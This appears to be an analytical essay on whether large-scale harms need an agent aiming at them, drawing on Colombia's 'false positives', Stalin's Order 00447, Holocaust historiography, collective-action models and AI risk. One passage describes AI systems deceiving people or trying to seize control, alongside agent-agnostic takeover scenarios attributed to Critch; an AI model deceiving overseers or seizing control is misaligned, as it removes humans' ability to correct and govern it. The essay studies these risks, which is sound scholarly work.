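# Do catastrophes need someone aiming at them? Institutional incentives, goal-directed optimisation and AI risk

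## What exactly is in dispute?

Historians, social scientists and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers explain large-scale harm in two broad ways. Some explanations attribute it to someone who wanted the harm, or wanted something that required it, and steered events towards it. Others attribute it to institutions whose members did what their jobs rewarded, with a result that none of them chose. Scholars have long argued over which kind of explanation fits genocides, famines and industrial poisonings, and researchers now have the same argument about the risks of advanced AI. Some think the greatest danger is a machine that pursues its own goal and overpowers humanity. Others expect the damage to come from competition between firms and states, and from people steadily handing decisions over to machines, without any machine aiming at it.

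A single event can fit both explanations. Between 2002 and 2008, Colombian soldiers murdered civilians and reported them as guerrillas shot in combat. Colombians call these killings "false positives", and the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights has estimated that there were up to 5,000 victims. *The Perils of High-Powered Incentives* (Acemoglu, Fergusson and colleagues, 2020) recounts the case of a Colonel Borja, who commanded a special unit and confessed to 57 of the killings. Soldiers lured men to remote places, shot them and put weapons on the bodies. The staging was sometimes careless, and press photographs showed one dead man with his right boot on his left foot. The killings were deliberate, and on this account the men died because particular officers decided that they should.

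One can also tell the story without naming an officer. After Álvaro Uribe became president in 2002, the army began to reward soldiers for dead guerrillas with money, leave, medals and promotion. A secret directive of November 2005 set out a schedule of payments. It capped the number of rewards for guerrilla leaders but not for ordinary fighters, did not require a superior to approve operations beforehand, and let units justify a killing with intelligence they gathered afterwards. Meanwhile the army nearly tripled in size and ran short of generals, so it put colonels in charge of brigades. Colonels needed results to become generals. False positives rose most where colonels commanded more of the brigades and where the courts were weak. Acemoglu and colleagues concede that they cannot rule out other causes, but they found no such difference between areas before the rewards began, and it disappeared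 after the rewards ended.

Both accounts are true. Borja aimed at deaths. His character cannot explain why officers like him turned up all over the country in the same few years, but the rewards can. Still, people had to act on those rewards, and in early 2014 prosecutors were investigating only 4,262 members of the forces, about one in a hundred of the army at its largest. The true share was surely higher, since hardly any of these killings led to a conviction. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, compares the two styles of explanation to chemistry and biology as descriptions of the human body. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) he argues that they are compatible but suggest different places to intervene. The remaining dispute is over how much people's aims contribute in a given case, how much their roles and rewards do, and whether roles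 and rewards could ever be enough on their own.

### Goals, optimisers and institutions

A *goal-directed system* is a person, organisation or machine that picks actions because it expects them to bring about a particular outcome. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a test for this, which is whether the system would act differently if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit will choose a different price once it learns that its customers have changed, whereas a rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe will do nothing if someone widens the pipe.

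Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. Cheese lies on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the side it heads for with probability 0.75 and otherwise slides to the opposite side. Heading right therefore gets it the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and heading left with probability 0.30. The test of whether the mouse was heading right to get the cheese is whether it switches to heading left once it learns that the odds have been swapped.

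By this check, a thermostat has no goal by itself, because it does not adapt when someone turns the heater into a cooler, but it does have one when considered together with the engineers who would have designed it differently. Kenton and colleagues accept this awkward consequence. Something similar is probably true of a rule book and the ministry that keeps rewriting it.

*Optimiser* is a broad term for anything that reliably pushes the world towards a narrow set of outcomes, whether by planning or by selection (some variants survive and spread while others drop out, as with species or firms in a market). Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimising system as one that tends to reach a small set of end states from many starting points, despite disturbances along the way. A growing tree qualifies, though it doesn't plan. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley also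 qualifies, but only weakly, and the definition is so broad that an epidemic is hard to exclude.

An *institution* is a set of roles and rules that outlasts the people in it, such as a firm, a ministry, an army or a market. People disagree about whether an institution can itself be an optimiser. An *incentive* is a reward or penalty that a role attaches to an action, whoever holds the role. A colonel's prospect of promotion is an incentive, unlike a private grudge. An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape its future.

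### Intending a harm, accepting it, overlooking it

"Nobody aimed at it" can mean several things. People *intend* a harm when it is their goal or a means to their goal. An officer who kills a farmer to improve his statistics intends the death as much as a sadist does, even though he may feel no hatred. People *foresee and accept* a harm when they expect it and go ahead even though they would rather avoid it, like an officer who shells a guerrilla position knowing that families live next to it. They *negligently ignore* a harm when they fail to take the ordinary care that would have revealed it. A harm is *unknown* when nobody at the time could reasonably have foreseen it. For example, the chemists who introduced chlorofluorocarbons as a safe refrigerant around 1930 could not have known that these chemicals would damage the ozone layer.

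Lawyers draw similar distinctions. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria for assessing AI systems, reports a definition of intentionality that Chiappetta and Mahari drew from American case law and philosophy. The definition lists purpose and foresight separately, so someone can foresee a result without having it as their purpose.

It is unclear how to classify the people who designed Colombia's rewards, because they may have foreseen the murders or failed to consider the risk. Acemoglu and colleagues take the scheme as given and do not examine what its designers expected. But the danger was already known, because the US military had rewarded body counts in Vietnam, where soldiers came to count dead civilians as enemy fighters.

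There is better evidence about the soldiers, and it does not depend on confessions. In the model that Acemoglu and colleagues use, civilian deaths grow with χ·a<sub>T</sub> + a<sub>F</sub>, plus chance, where a<sub>T</sub> is effort against real guerrillas, χ measures how far that effort also kills bystanders, and a<sub>F</sub> is effort that goes into killing civilians on purpose. If the deaths had been collateral damage, they should have risen and fallen with guerrilla deaths. Instead, guerrilla deaths declined during the reward years while false positives surged, and weak courts were associated with more civilian deaths but not with more guerrilla deaths. So a<sub>F</sub> was large, and the incentives had produced the intention to kill civilians.

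Tobias Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, sorts s-risks along related lines. These are possible futures with suffering on a scale far beyond anything that exists today. He calls an s-risk *agential* when someone actively wants to cause harm, from sadism, hatred or vengeance, and *incidental* when suffering is a by-product of an efficient way to get something else. *Natural* s-risks involve no powerful agent, as with the hunger and disease of wild animals. His model for the incidental kind is factory farming, though its present scale is too small to count as an s-risk. People want cheap meat, and the cheapest way to produce it makes animals miserable. Some of those responsible are indifferent, while others would prefer a kinder method but will not pay for it.

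Baumann's scheme is coarser than the four states of mind, since incidental harm covers most of what lies between intention and the absence of any agent. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours uses the same three labels but draws the boundaries differently, counting indifference to other groups, and conflicts that leave all sides worse off, as agential. The harm done by an indifferent meat company could therefore be incidental under Baumann's scheme and agential under 80,000 Hours'. The label also has practical consequences. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risk factors for s-risks*, Baumann treats indifference as a danger in its own right, but adds that more compassion might not reduce agential harm and could even increase it.

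### Two tests

States of mind are hard to establish, especially for an organisation or a machine. Two questions about what would happen under different conditions are easier to answer. In the *replacement test*, we ask whether the harm would still have happened if a different person had held the key role. In the *obstacle test*, we ask whether the process finds another route to the same outcome when something blocks the first one. In Flint's valley, for example, a barrier across the slope stops the ball, but a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom lifts it over.

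A lone assassin's plan to shoot a minister at a railway station shows the textbook pattern for a harm that somebody is aiming at. There would be no plot with another person in his place. If the minister travels by car instead, the assassin finds out where the car will stop.

In a price war, rival firms undercut one another until none of them makes money. A new chief executive at one firm would face the same rivals and customers, and would probably cut prices too. Preventing price cuts doesn't reliably protect profits either. Until 1978 the US government controlled airline fares, so airlines competed by adding flights and improving meals, which used up much of their profit. Every airline wanted passengers, and none wanted thin profits. A process can therefore lead to an outcome that nobody is seeking, even when one route to it is blocked.

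A bureaucracy meeting a quota is harder. In July 1937 the NKVD, the Soviet secret police, issued Order 00447, which gave each region a number of people to shoot and a number to send to camps: 75,950 and 193,000 in all, to be completed in four months. Its chief, Nikolai Yezhov, invited requests for higher numbers. As Paul Gregory, in *The Great Terror*, tells it, regional leaders concluded that not asking would look like inertia, or worse, like the conduct of a class enemy, and requests flooded in. The Dmitriev Affair's *Yezhov’s initial quotas for 1st and 2nd category arrests, July 1937* gives the outcome after sixteen months as 767,000 people sentenced, 387,000 of whom the police shot. (Gregory's own figure for the shot is 681,000, which is close to the usual total for all the political executions of those two years, not for this order alone.)

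For these killings, the result of the replacement test depends on who is replaced. Replacing a provincial official would have changed hardly anything. The police arrested members of the troikas, the three-man tribunals that passed the sentences, but Stalin kept appointing others and the sentencing went on. With a different man in Stalin's position, Order 00447 would probably not have existed. The operation started with his telegram and stopped when he stopped it, and according to a history from the Hoover Institution, he went much further than Yezhov had proposed.

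The result of the obstacle test also depends on which outcome is being tested. One police officer in a remote Siberian town complained that he could process only three cases a day. With "simplified procedures" he submitted 260 cases for execution in under two weeks. The process was very good at overcoming obstacles to reaching the target number, but not comparably good at overcoming obstacles to killing any particular person, since someone else could be substituted. Whether the bureaucracy "had a goal" thus depends partly on which outcome the observer picks. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes much further, concluding that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, only how well a formal model fits a system. That seems too strong for present purposes. Once someone has specified the outcome, whether a different official or rule would have changed it is a question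 of fact, even if the evidence is poor.

The evidence is usually poor, though. When General Salgado took over the Colombian brigade in which Borja's unit served, he opened an investigation and fired Borja, and reported killings fell from 181 a year to 60. But Salgado was already a general, so he no longer needed the promotion that colonels were competing for. The brigade got a new commander and a new incentive at the same time, so we can't tell which of them caused the drop.

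An AI agent can already pass a simple obstacle test. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), researchers placed an agent in a grid world where a locked door blocked the way to its goal. It fetched the key and opened the door every time. Yet keys and other goal-like objects also influenced its behaviour when they served no purpose. This is perhaps because keys usually mean progress in games, in which case some of what looked like planning may have been a learned association.

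The two tests also give different results in other cases. A crowd crush at a narrow exit would happen with almost any set of people in the crowd, but if the exit were wider, nothing would seek another way to crush them. A harm may also survive every change of personnel and still have people aiming at it. Critch's example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them gets distracted, the rest keep going and the straggler hurries to catch up; anyone may lead and anyone may follow. The group would get there without any given member, but only because all of them want dinner. The replacement test can therefore establish that a harm did not need a particular person's aim, but not that it needed nobody's.

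### Three claims that people run together

The weakest claim is that some catastrophes have no agent directing them. Earthquakes prove this, so the interesting version is limited to catastrophes that people cause. One well-documented case would be enough to prove that version.

The claim that *most* man-made catastrophes lack a directing agent is about frequency. Testing it requires a list of cases and a rule for counting them, and the answer may well depend on whether one counts events or deaths. It also requires deciding how to classify mixed cases like Order 00447, where one man set the direction and thousands of officials competed to go further.

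Another disputed claim is that the worst possible catastrophes, including existential ones, could happen without a directing agent. History bears on this only indirectly, since humanity has not had an existential catastrophe. Critch's essay consists largely of stories in which humanity dies out with no single human or machine responsible, and such stories can make a possibility vivid without showing how likely it is. Someone might accept that nobody directed most past disasters and still think that killing everyone, including people who hide, adapt and fight back, would take something that kept looking for other ways to do it. Conversely, someone might blame dictators for most historical mass killing and still fear that an economy run by machines could displace humans without anyone intending it.

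For AI, the answer matters because the two accounts imply different warning signs and remedies. If the danger comes from AI systems pursuing the wrong goals, the warning signs would be individual systems deceiving people or trying to seize control, and the urgent task is to give AI systems the right goals. If it comes from institutional incentives, the warning sign would be growing dependence on machines that may each behave well, and the urgent task is to ease the competition that pushes people to hand over control.

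## How can incentives produce a disaster that nobody set out to cause?

Competition is only one way incentives can do damage that nobody wants. The simplest way involves an *externality*, a cost that falls on people other than whoever chose the action. In *The Non-Libertarian FAQ* (2017), the blogger Scott Alexander imagines selling his house to an amateur wasp farmer. Both are happy with the sale, but the neighbours, whom nobody consulted, get stung every couple of days.

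An externality explains why people might put up with harming others, but not why they would ruin themselves or why conscientious people end up doing what careless people do. Those last two outcomes can happen when many people make the same decision at once.

### A hundred firms and a safeguard

In a hypothetical example, a hundred firms operate around a lake, and each can pay $1 million for a safeguard against pollution. A firm that skips it causes $10 million of harm, spread equally across all hundred firms, so each one, including the polluter, loses $100,000. Skipping the safeguard therefore saves a firm $1 million and costs it $100,000.

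| Other firms that omit the safeguard | Loss to a firm that pays | Loss to a firm that omits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 50 | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| 99 | 10.9 | 10.0 |

When k other firms omit the safeguard, a firm loses 1 + 0.1k if it pays for the safeguard and 0.1(k + 1) if it doesn't. Omitting it saves the firm 0.9, however many others do the same. So all 100 firms omit it and each loses 10, when each would have lost only 1 if they had all paid.

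Every firm here would vote for a rule that forced all hundred to pay. A voluntary agreement is harder to sustain. If eleven firms agreed to pay, each would lose 9.9, slightly less than the 10 it would lose if nobody paid. But the 89 firms outside the agreement would each lose only 8.9, and a member that left would cut its own loss to 9.

Alexander tells the same story about a thousand fish farms, each earning $1,000 a month. Waste from one farm lowers every farm's earnings by $1, and a filter costs $300. Every farmer except Mike signs a pact to use filters, so Mike makes $999 a month while the others make $699. The others notice and start disconnecting their filters. Alexander thinks something like this destroyed the northern cod fishery off Canada, where any crew that held back would have left more fish for its competitors.

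Suppose instead that the pollution flows down a river to a town and doesn't affect the firms. They all still omit the safeguard, but each is now 1 better off than if they had all paid for it. Together they gain 100 and the town loses 1,000. In the first version, the firms themselves want to escape the arrangement and would welcome a regulator. Here only the townspeople do, and the firms could spend anything less than 100 on keeping the regulator away and still gain.

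The town has ten times as much at stake, but it may have trouble acting on it. If a million residents lose $1,000 each, a resident who campaigns alone takes on all the trouble for a millionth of the benefit. Customers who want to help face a similar problem. In another of Alexander's examples, a million people each spend $100 a year on widgets from a company that makes an extra $10 million by doing something appalling. The only rival charges $150. A customer who switches is $50 worse off and costs the company $100 in sales, too little for it to notice. The boycott gives the company a financial reason to stop only when more than 100,000 people join and the lost sales exceed the extra $10 million. By then, any one of them could go back to the cheaper widgets without making any difference.

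Most real cases probably lie between the two versions. If a fraction f of the harm falls on the firms, each loses 10f when they all omit the safeguard, so they want a binding rule only if f is more than a tenth. The philosopher Jonathan Wolff makes a related distinction in his chapter of Browne and McKeown's *What Is Structural Injustice?* (2024). If everybody burns wood they gathered in the forest and everybody breathes the smoke, he sees a harm but not necessarily an injustice. Injustice is easier to establish when some people profit from others' losses, although Wolff doesn't think anyone has to profit.

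The difference also affects the obstacle test. None of the firms wanted to poison the town, but they have reason to lobby against a proposed filter rule, delay it or look for a loophole. People are then working to preserve the cause of a harm that began as a by-product, and that harm may become as hard to stop as an intended one.

### Selection, and the supplier who says yes

Firms don't need to calculate any of this. Suppose that a tenth of a country's road freight travels with hauliers who skimp on brakes, perhaps out of habit, and that the savings let them grow by 5 per cent a year while careful hauliers grow by 2 per cent. After fifty years the skimpers carry about a third of the freight, and after a century about two thirds, even though nobody has changed their mind about brakes. Superiors select officials in a similar way when they promote whoever reports the best figures, as happened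 with the Colombian colonels.

In the haulage example a regulator has decades to notice, but selection is much quicker when buyers look for the lowest price. Suppose that a clothing chain can choose among 20 suppliers, and that each is scrupulous with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The chance that all of them are scrupulous is 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 0.12, so the chance that at least one is not is about 0.88. If cutting corners makes that supplier the cheapest, and it has the capacity to fill the order, the shirts will probably come from a sweatshop even though most suppliers are scrupulous.

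Removing the culprit often doesn't help, because if at least one supplier is unscrupulous, the probability that there is another is 0.69. Critch calls this kind of process agent-agnostic, meaning that it tends to reach the same end whichever agents carry out its steps. Better people would help, but they would have to be much better. If each supplier were scrupulous with probability 0.99, the chance of at least one bad one would fall to 0.18. These figures also assume that the suppliers act independently. If a shared culture or a common inspector made them all honest or all dishonest together, the chance would be only 0.1, even without better people.

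### Moloch, and what keeps him in check

Alexander extended his fish farm example into a broader argument in the essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). Moloch is an ancient god to whom worshippers supposedly sacrificed their children, and the poet Allen Ginsberg used the name for whatever fills a rich civilisation with prisons and smokestacks. Alexander attributes such outcomes to competition that nobody controls. People competing for profit, votes or territory find that they can gain more of it by giving up something else they value. Those who make the sacrifice get ahead, and the others have to copy them or drop out. Everyone ends up in roughly the same position as before, but without the thing they gave up. He calls such situations multipolar traps and gives arms races, scientific publishing and cancer as examples.

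The essay groups together cases that the two versions of the safeguard game separate. Countries in an arms race would all gain from a treaty that held. Garment makers who cut wages because their rivals do may end up no richer, but their customers get cheaper clothes and would not gain from an agreement to stop the cuts.

Alexander also gives four reasons why life isn't already much worse. Resources are sometimes plentiful enough that people can keep things that don't help them compete. Cruelty has physical limits, since starving slaves do little work. Firms and politicians have to please customers and voters. And people make agreements and enforce them. He expects technology to weaken all of these restraints. A coffee plantation, for example, has to satisfy both its customers and its pickers, but customers won't object to a new pesticide if they don't know its effects, and the plantation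 won't need pickers once a robot can do their work. His remedy is odd for an essay about harm that nobody intends, because he wants to put an extremely powerful goal-directed system, a single guardian with human values, in charge of everything.

Less drastic remedies look better if the traps are weaker than Alexander thinks. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply to the essay, objects that he seems to assume that people are completely selfish, and suggests that niceness could win if they were only 95 per cent selfish. Suppose each of the hundred firms counts other firms' losses at a fraction w of its own. Omitting the safeguard then costs a firm 0.1 + 9.9w, so it will pay for the safeguard once w is above 1/11, or about 9 per cent. Five per cent is not quite enough. A little kindness can therefore remove some traps, but on Alexander's lake, where a $300 filter spares the other farmers $999,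 w would have to be about 30 per cent.

The kinder firms also have to survive, and that depends on how strong the competition is. A firm with comfortable profits can pay 1 for a safeguard and stay in business, but a firm close to bankruptcy can't unless its rivals pay too. So for the model to apply to scrupulous firms as well as greedy ones, competition has to be strong.

Such a disaster also needs weak enforcement. A fine changes a firm's decision if the fine times the chance of getting caught exceeds 0.9. A fine of 1 is enough if inspectors catch every offender, but if they catch one in twenty, the fine must exceed 18, which a small firm may be unable to pay.

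The model also depends on the number of firms. If fewer than ten shared the harm of 10, each would bear more than 1 of the harm it caused, which is more than the safeguard costs, so it would buy the safeguard unprompted. The model also assumes that the firms choose only once, or in secret. If they instead chose every year, could see who omitted the safeguard, and threatened to stop buying it permanently if any firm did so, a firm that omitted it would gain 0.9 in the first year but be 9 worse off in every later year. With a hundred firms such a threat is hard to believe, because carrying it out hurts everyone, but with five or six neighbours it might work well.

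### Bad targets and many hands

A monopoly or a ministry can also produce unwanted disasters, commonly by rewarding people for a number that is meant to represent something else. Suppose a ministry pays factory inspectors per inspection, and every factory has ten dangerous faults. A thorough inspection takes four hours and finds eight of them, while a quick one takes an hour and finds one. In a forty-hour week, a thorough inspector visits ten factories and finds 80 faults, while a quick one visits forty and finds 40. If the inspectors switch from thorough to quick, the ministry sees four times as many inspections, but the inspectors find half as many faults. Economists call this Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Colombia's rewards had the same flaw, because commanders could count bodies much more easily than they could establish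 who the dead were.

Dividing up work can by itself cause a disaster, even if nobody cheats. Suppose an engineer at a chemical plant knows that a valve sticks in cold weather, a scheduler knows that the plant will restart in January, and a purchasing clerk knows that the backup valve hasn't arrived. Each fact is harmless alone, and nobody has the job of putting them together. When many members of an organisation contribute to a result in different ways, it can be hard to say who is responsible for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the "problem of many hands". Braham and van Hees divide the problem into *responsibility voids*, where nobody is responsible for the outcome, and *fragmented* responsibility, where different people are responsible for different features of it. An explosion at the plant would leave a void if nobody there could have been expected to ask about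 the valve, but responsibility would be fragmented if all three employees had ignored a rule about reporting problems.

Thompson (2017) argues in *Designing Responsibility* that investigators can identify responsible individuals much more often than they usually try to. An executive who rewarded drilling teams for finishing fast should have known that they were likely to skip checks, so he is not excused by not knowing which team would skip which check. Thompson concedes that these individual faults often look small beside the damage, even when added together. He therefore wants organisations to appoint people to look for flaws in the structure itself, who will be to blame if they fail to do so. They would need to be independent and also know the organisation well, which is difficult to combine because the best information tends to come from friends on the inside.

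### Does talk of structures let people off?

The supplier calculation seems to give every sweatshop owner the excuse that if he had refused the order, someone else would have taken it. Thompson replies that if this excuse works for one person, it works for everyone, and nobody is responsible. He suggests counting an action as a cause if it *would* have been necessary had nobody else done enough to bring about the result. In *How should we conceive of individual consumer responsibility to address labour injustices?*, Barry and Macdonald give the example of ten people who push a rock down a hill onto a car when any five of them could have done it. Nobody's push was necessary, but all ten can still owe the owner for the car. Asking whether someone else would have done the same thing is useful for working out how to prevent a harm, but failing to find an indispensable person doesn't show that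 everyone is innocent.

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young examines this problem in *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2005), with the clothing trade as her main example. The American retailer J.C. Penney bought from more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries. In the Philippines, its orders passed through an importer, an exporter and a contractor before reaching small factories, which gave some of the sewing to people working at home. Factory owners say competitors constantly undercut them, and they are often right. Governments of poor countries say they have to exempt export factories from taxes and regulation or investment will go elsewhere. Young calls the result a *structural injustice*. Many people pursue their own goals within accepted rules, and the combined effect exposes large groups to domination or deprivation while others prosper.

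She contrasts two ideas of responsibility. On the *liability model*, one looks for the people who knowingly and voluntarily caused a past harm, and blames or punishes them. On her *social connection model*, everyone who contributes to an unjust process, including the shopper who buys the shirt, shares a responsibility to help change it, which they can do only by organising with others. This responsibility mainly concerns the future and doesn't imply guilt.

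Critics object that describing sweatshops in this way excuses people who had a choice. McKeown (2024), in *Pure, Avoidable, and Deliberate Structural Injustice*, argues that structures make some choices harder without dictating what anyone does, and that powerful people have the most freedom to choose. She calls an injustice *pure* if nobody intended it, could have foreseen it or can remedy it, and she doubts whether any real case qualifies. An injustice is *avoidable* if it is foreseeable and someone with the power to fix it fails to. She puts American housing deprivation in this group, partly because a legal aid programme in the South Bronx prevented eviction in 86 per cent of its cases. An injustice is *deliberate* if powerful people keep it going because they profit from it, and sweatshops are her example.

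Young died in 2006, long before McKeown's chapter appeared, but she had already replied to the general charge in her paper. She keeps the liability model and adds to it. In her view, the thugs who beat up workers and the managers who hire them are guilty of crimes, and American authorities that don't enforce their own labour laws have no excuse. But she argues that convicting the guilty doesn't absolve everyone else, and that those with more power to change the process bear more responsibility for changing it. She also had a practical reason for blaming fewer people, since people who feel accused look for someone else to accuse.

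This is convincing about the thugs and the managers but weaker on the multinational retailers. Young thought their executives were right to be indignant when activists seemed to blame them for factory conditions. McKeown points out that these companies lobby, and set themselves lax codes of conduct, to keep labour cheap. In this they resemble the lakeside firms that spend money to keep the regulator away from the town. It isn't obvious whether they intend the sweatshops or only foresee them, and the philosopher Vittorio Bufacchi complains that McKeown doesn't analyse intention closely enough to tell. Still, a company that lobbies against a minimum wage does intend wages to stay low. Its executives may sincerely regret the sixteen-hour shifts, but they can't blame competition for the low wages, because a minimum wage would have bound their competitors too.

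## Did the Holocaust need a master plan, and did its perpetrators need to share the aim?

Nazi Germany and its helpers murdered about six million Jews. The people who shot them or ran the gas chambers were trying to kill them, so the deaths were not a side effect. Historians have argued about where that intention came from. Some think Adolf Hitler formed it early and acted on it when he could. Others think officials competing with one another arrived at it in 1941, through steps that nobody had planned.

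Timothy Mason, a British Marxist historian, named the two sides at a conference in 1979 and in his 1981 essay *Intention and explanation*. *Intentionalists* explained Nazi policy by the aims of the leaders, above all Hitler, while *functionalists* explained it by how the regime worked, with its rival offices and improvised decisions. Mason criticised both sides, but *Functionalists vs. Intentionalists* (Bessel, 2003) traces much of his hostility to the intentionalists to Marxism, which holds that historians who concentrate on stated intentions miss the underlying logic. The German historian Karl Dietrich Bracher had already accused the functionalists of avoiding the question of guilt and so trivialising Nazism. Young's critics later had the same quarrel with her about sweatshops, though it was much less bitter.

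### The case for a plan

The American historian Lucy Dawidowicz defended the most extreme form of the intentionalist view in *The War Against the Jews* (1975). She held that murder was Hitler's goal from the beginning, according to the Jewish Women's Archive's *Lucy S. Dawidowicz*. Hitler's words give her plenty of support. In 1919, in his first political document, he named the "removal of the Jews altogether" as the final goal. In January 1939 he told the German parliament that another world war would bring the destruction of the Jewish race in Europe. Joseph Goebbels, his propaganda minister, recalled this "prophecy" in his diary in December 1941. He wrote that it had been no empty phrase, and that now the world war had come, the extermination of the Jews had to follow, as quoted in Rees's *The charge against the Fuhrer, like the one against Irving, is proved*.

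Hitler's authority mattered as much as his words. In August 1941 he refused requests from Goebbels and Reinhard Heydrich, the head of the security police, to begin deporting Germany's Jews. He changed his mind in mid-September, and the first train left on 15 October. Two of the most powerful men in Germany could not start the deportations without his approval, so it is hard to believe that anybody started the extermination without it. Ian Kershaw, a biographer of Hitler, told Laurence Rees in the interview *Hitler and the Holocaust* that this idea stretches credulity too far.

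Historians have found no written order from Hitler for the Holocaust. Fleming argues in *Hitler and the Final Solution* that Hitler gave the order personally and took elaborate precautions to hide it. According to Kirkus Reviews, one of the book's main themes is that officials at every level treated "the Führer's wish" as an order. This informality had a precedent in the killing of more than 70,000 mentally ill and disabled Germans, which Hitler had authorised with a few typed lines on his private notepaper.

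The intentionalists' other strong evidence is that the killing continued even when it damaged the war effort. Late in 1941, German administrators in the occupied Baltic region asked whether they should kill all Jews, whatever their age, sex or economic value. Officials in Berlin replied on 18 December that "economic interests are to be disregarded on principle". The historian Jonathan Steinberg gives two more examples. Jews were in effect all of Ukraine's skilled craftsmen, and economic ministries complained that murdering them would make it impossible to exploit Ukrainian farming, but the murders continued. In 1944 the SS, the Nazi organisation that ran the camps, had its own diamond-cutting business in a Dutch concentration camp. An SS general tried to protect the business, but the Jewish diamond-cutters were still sent to the gas chambers.

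People who cared only about production or profit would have kept the diamond-cutters. The SS did keep some Jews alive as slave labourers, often only until they were exhausted. Still, cases like that of the diamond-cutters are good evidence that by the end of 1941 the regime wanted Jews dead for its own reasons, though they don't show whether Hitler had wanted that in 1919 or 1939.

### Expulsion plans that kept failing

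Functionalists point out that, for most of its time in power, the regime was trying to do something else.

| Period | Plan | What got in the way |
|---|---|---|
| 1933–39 | Drive Germany's Jews to emigrate | The conquest of Poland put another two and a half million Jews under German rule |
| 1939–40 | Deport Jews to a "reservation" near Lublin | The first transports caused chaos, and other Nazi leaders blocked the scheme |
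| Summer 1940 | Ship Europe's Jews to Madagascar | Britain remained undefeated, so the sea route stayed closed |
| 1941 | Deport them deep into the Soviet Union | The Red Army didn't collapse |

These plans were murderous too. Officials liked the Lublin region partly because its marshes might cause a "severe decimation" of the people sent there. But they were not plans to kill everyone. In a memorandum to Hitler in May 1940, Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, proposed shipping the Jews to a colony overseas and rejected the physical extermination of a people as "un-German and impossible". Hitler found the memorandum "very good and correct". It is unlikely to have been camouflage, because Himmler wrote it for Hitler himself.

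Browning (2023) warns in *Hitler, Antisemitism, and the Final Solution* against reading history backwards from Auschwitz. Had the Nazis carried out the Madagascar plan, he argues, historians would now quote the same speeches as proof that Hitler had intended Madagascar all along. Hitler told Admiral Raeder in 1939 that he didn't think some future problems through to the end, and the fate of the Jews may have been one of them.

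In *The Destruction of the European Jews* (1961), Raul Hilberg treated the bureaucracy as the main story. According to the historian Tom Lawson's review of the third edition, Hilberg described a process that ran from discriminatory laws to the seizure of businesses, then to ghettos and finally to murder, with each stage making the next possible. Almost every institution had its own officials for Jewish matters. No ministry for Jewish affairs ran the process, but a "shared comprehension" of what was wanted kept these officials moving in the same direction. Hilberg thought Hitler had probably made a decision by the end of the summer of 1941, but he put this in a footnote.

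The German historian Hans Mommsen first called Hitler a "weak dictator", also in a footnote. He meant that Hitler's will was sacred but that Hitler avoided governing. Hitler rarely settled disputes between his subordinates, and he last convened his cabinet in February 1938. According to an essay in Mommsen's memory from Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial institute, Mommsen didn't deny that leading Nazis had radical wishes. He wanted to know how the one that led to the Holocaust became action when so many others did not. He concluded that bureaucratic machinery mattered at least as much as antisemitic feeling, and that many participants acted from blind obedience, ambition or a wish to get along.

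Martin Broszat, another German historian, went further in 1977, suggesting that there had been no single decision to exterminate the Jews. In his account, Hitler was demanding a Europe without Jews, but the Soviet campaign had stalled, and there were no trains to deport people and nowhere to send them. Local officials responded by killing some of the Jews in their charge. Killing proved the simplest solution, and by 1942 the separate massacres had grown into a programme.

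Browning, in *A Reply to Martin Broszat Regarding the Origins of the Final Solution*, first published in German in 1981, disputes Broszat's evidence and reasoning. Broszat relied partly on unpublished fragments of Goebbels's diary from the second half of 1941, in which he found no mention of a plan for systematic extermination. But Goebbels was badly informed. In March 1942 he was still writing about sending Jews to Madagascar, weeks after junior officials in the Foreign Office had learned that the plan had been dropped. Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportations, and Rudolf Höss, the commandant of Auschwitz, both testified that their superiors told them of an extermination order in the summer of 1941. German planners expected tens of millions of Soviet citizens to starve once the army had taken their food, and Browning finds it inconceivable that the same government seriously meant to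 settle millions of Jews among them.

His best evidence is the case of about 2,000 Spanish Jews in France. In October 1941 Spain offered to move them to Spanish Morocco, and the German Foreign Office supported the move because it would get them out of Europe. Heydrich's office refused, partly because in Morocco the Jews would be out of reach of the "basic solution" to be carried out after the war. Within a week Germany had banned all Jewish emigration.

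In his reply, Browning thought Hitler had asked for an extermination plan in the summer of 1941 and approved it in October or November. He now places the decision to kill all Soviet Jews in late July, and the change from expelling the rest to exterminating them in September and October. As late as 2 September, the SS officer Rolf-Heinz Höppner complained in a memo that he couldn't plan camps for deportees until someone told him whether they were to live or be "totally eradicated". The memo counts against Dawidowicz, because no master plan had reached a man who would have had to carry it out. It also counts against Broszat, because Höppner was ready for either answer but would not choose one himself.

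Others prefer later dates. The German historian Christian Gerlach argues for 12 December 1941, when, according to Monteach in *The Führer's Decision*, Hitler announced a "decision in principle" to murder all of Europe's Jews. Mommsen rejected this too and never accepted that there had been a formal order. The timing affects the explanation, because Broszat thought frustration drove the Nazis to murder, but on Browning's chronology the most radical decisions came when Hitler believed he was winning, in July during the first advance into the Soviet Union and again in the weeks around the capture of Kiev. Browning seems to have the stronger argument, though a few weeks provide little evidence.

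### Working towards the Führer

Mommsen called the process that led to the murders *cumulative radicalisation*. Kershaw (1995), in *The concept of "cumulative radicalisation"*, describes it as a build-up of forces inside the regime that pushed one another into ever more radical measures and became harder to deflect. But this description doesn't explain why officials competed to be more brutal rather than to cut costs or work more efficiently.

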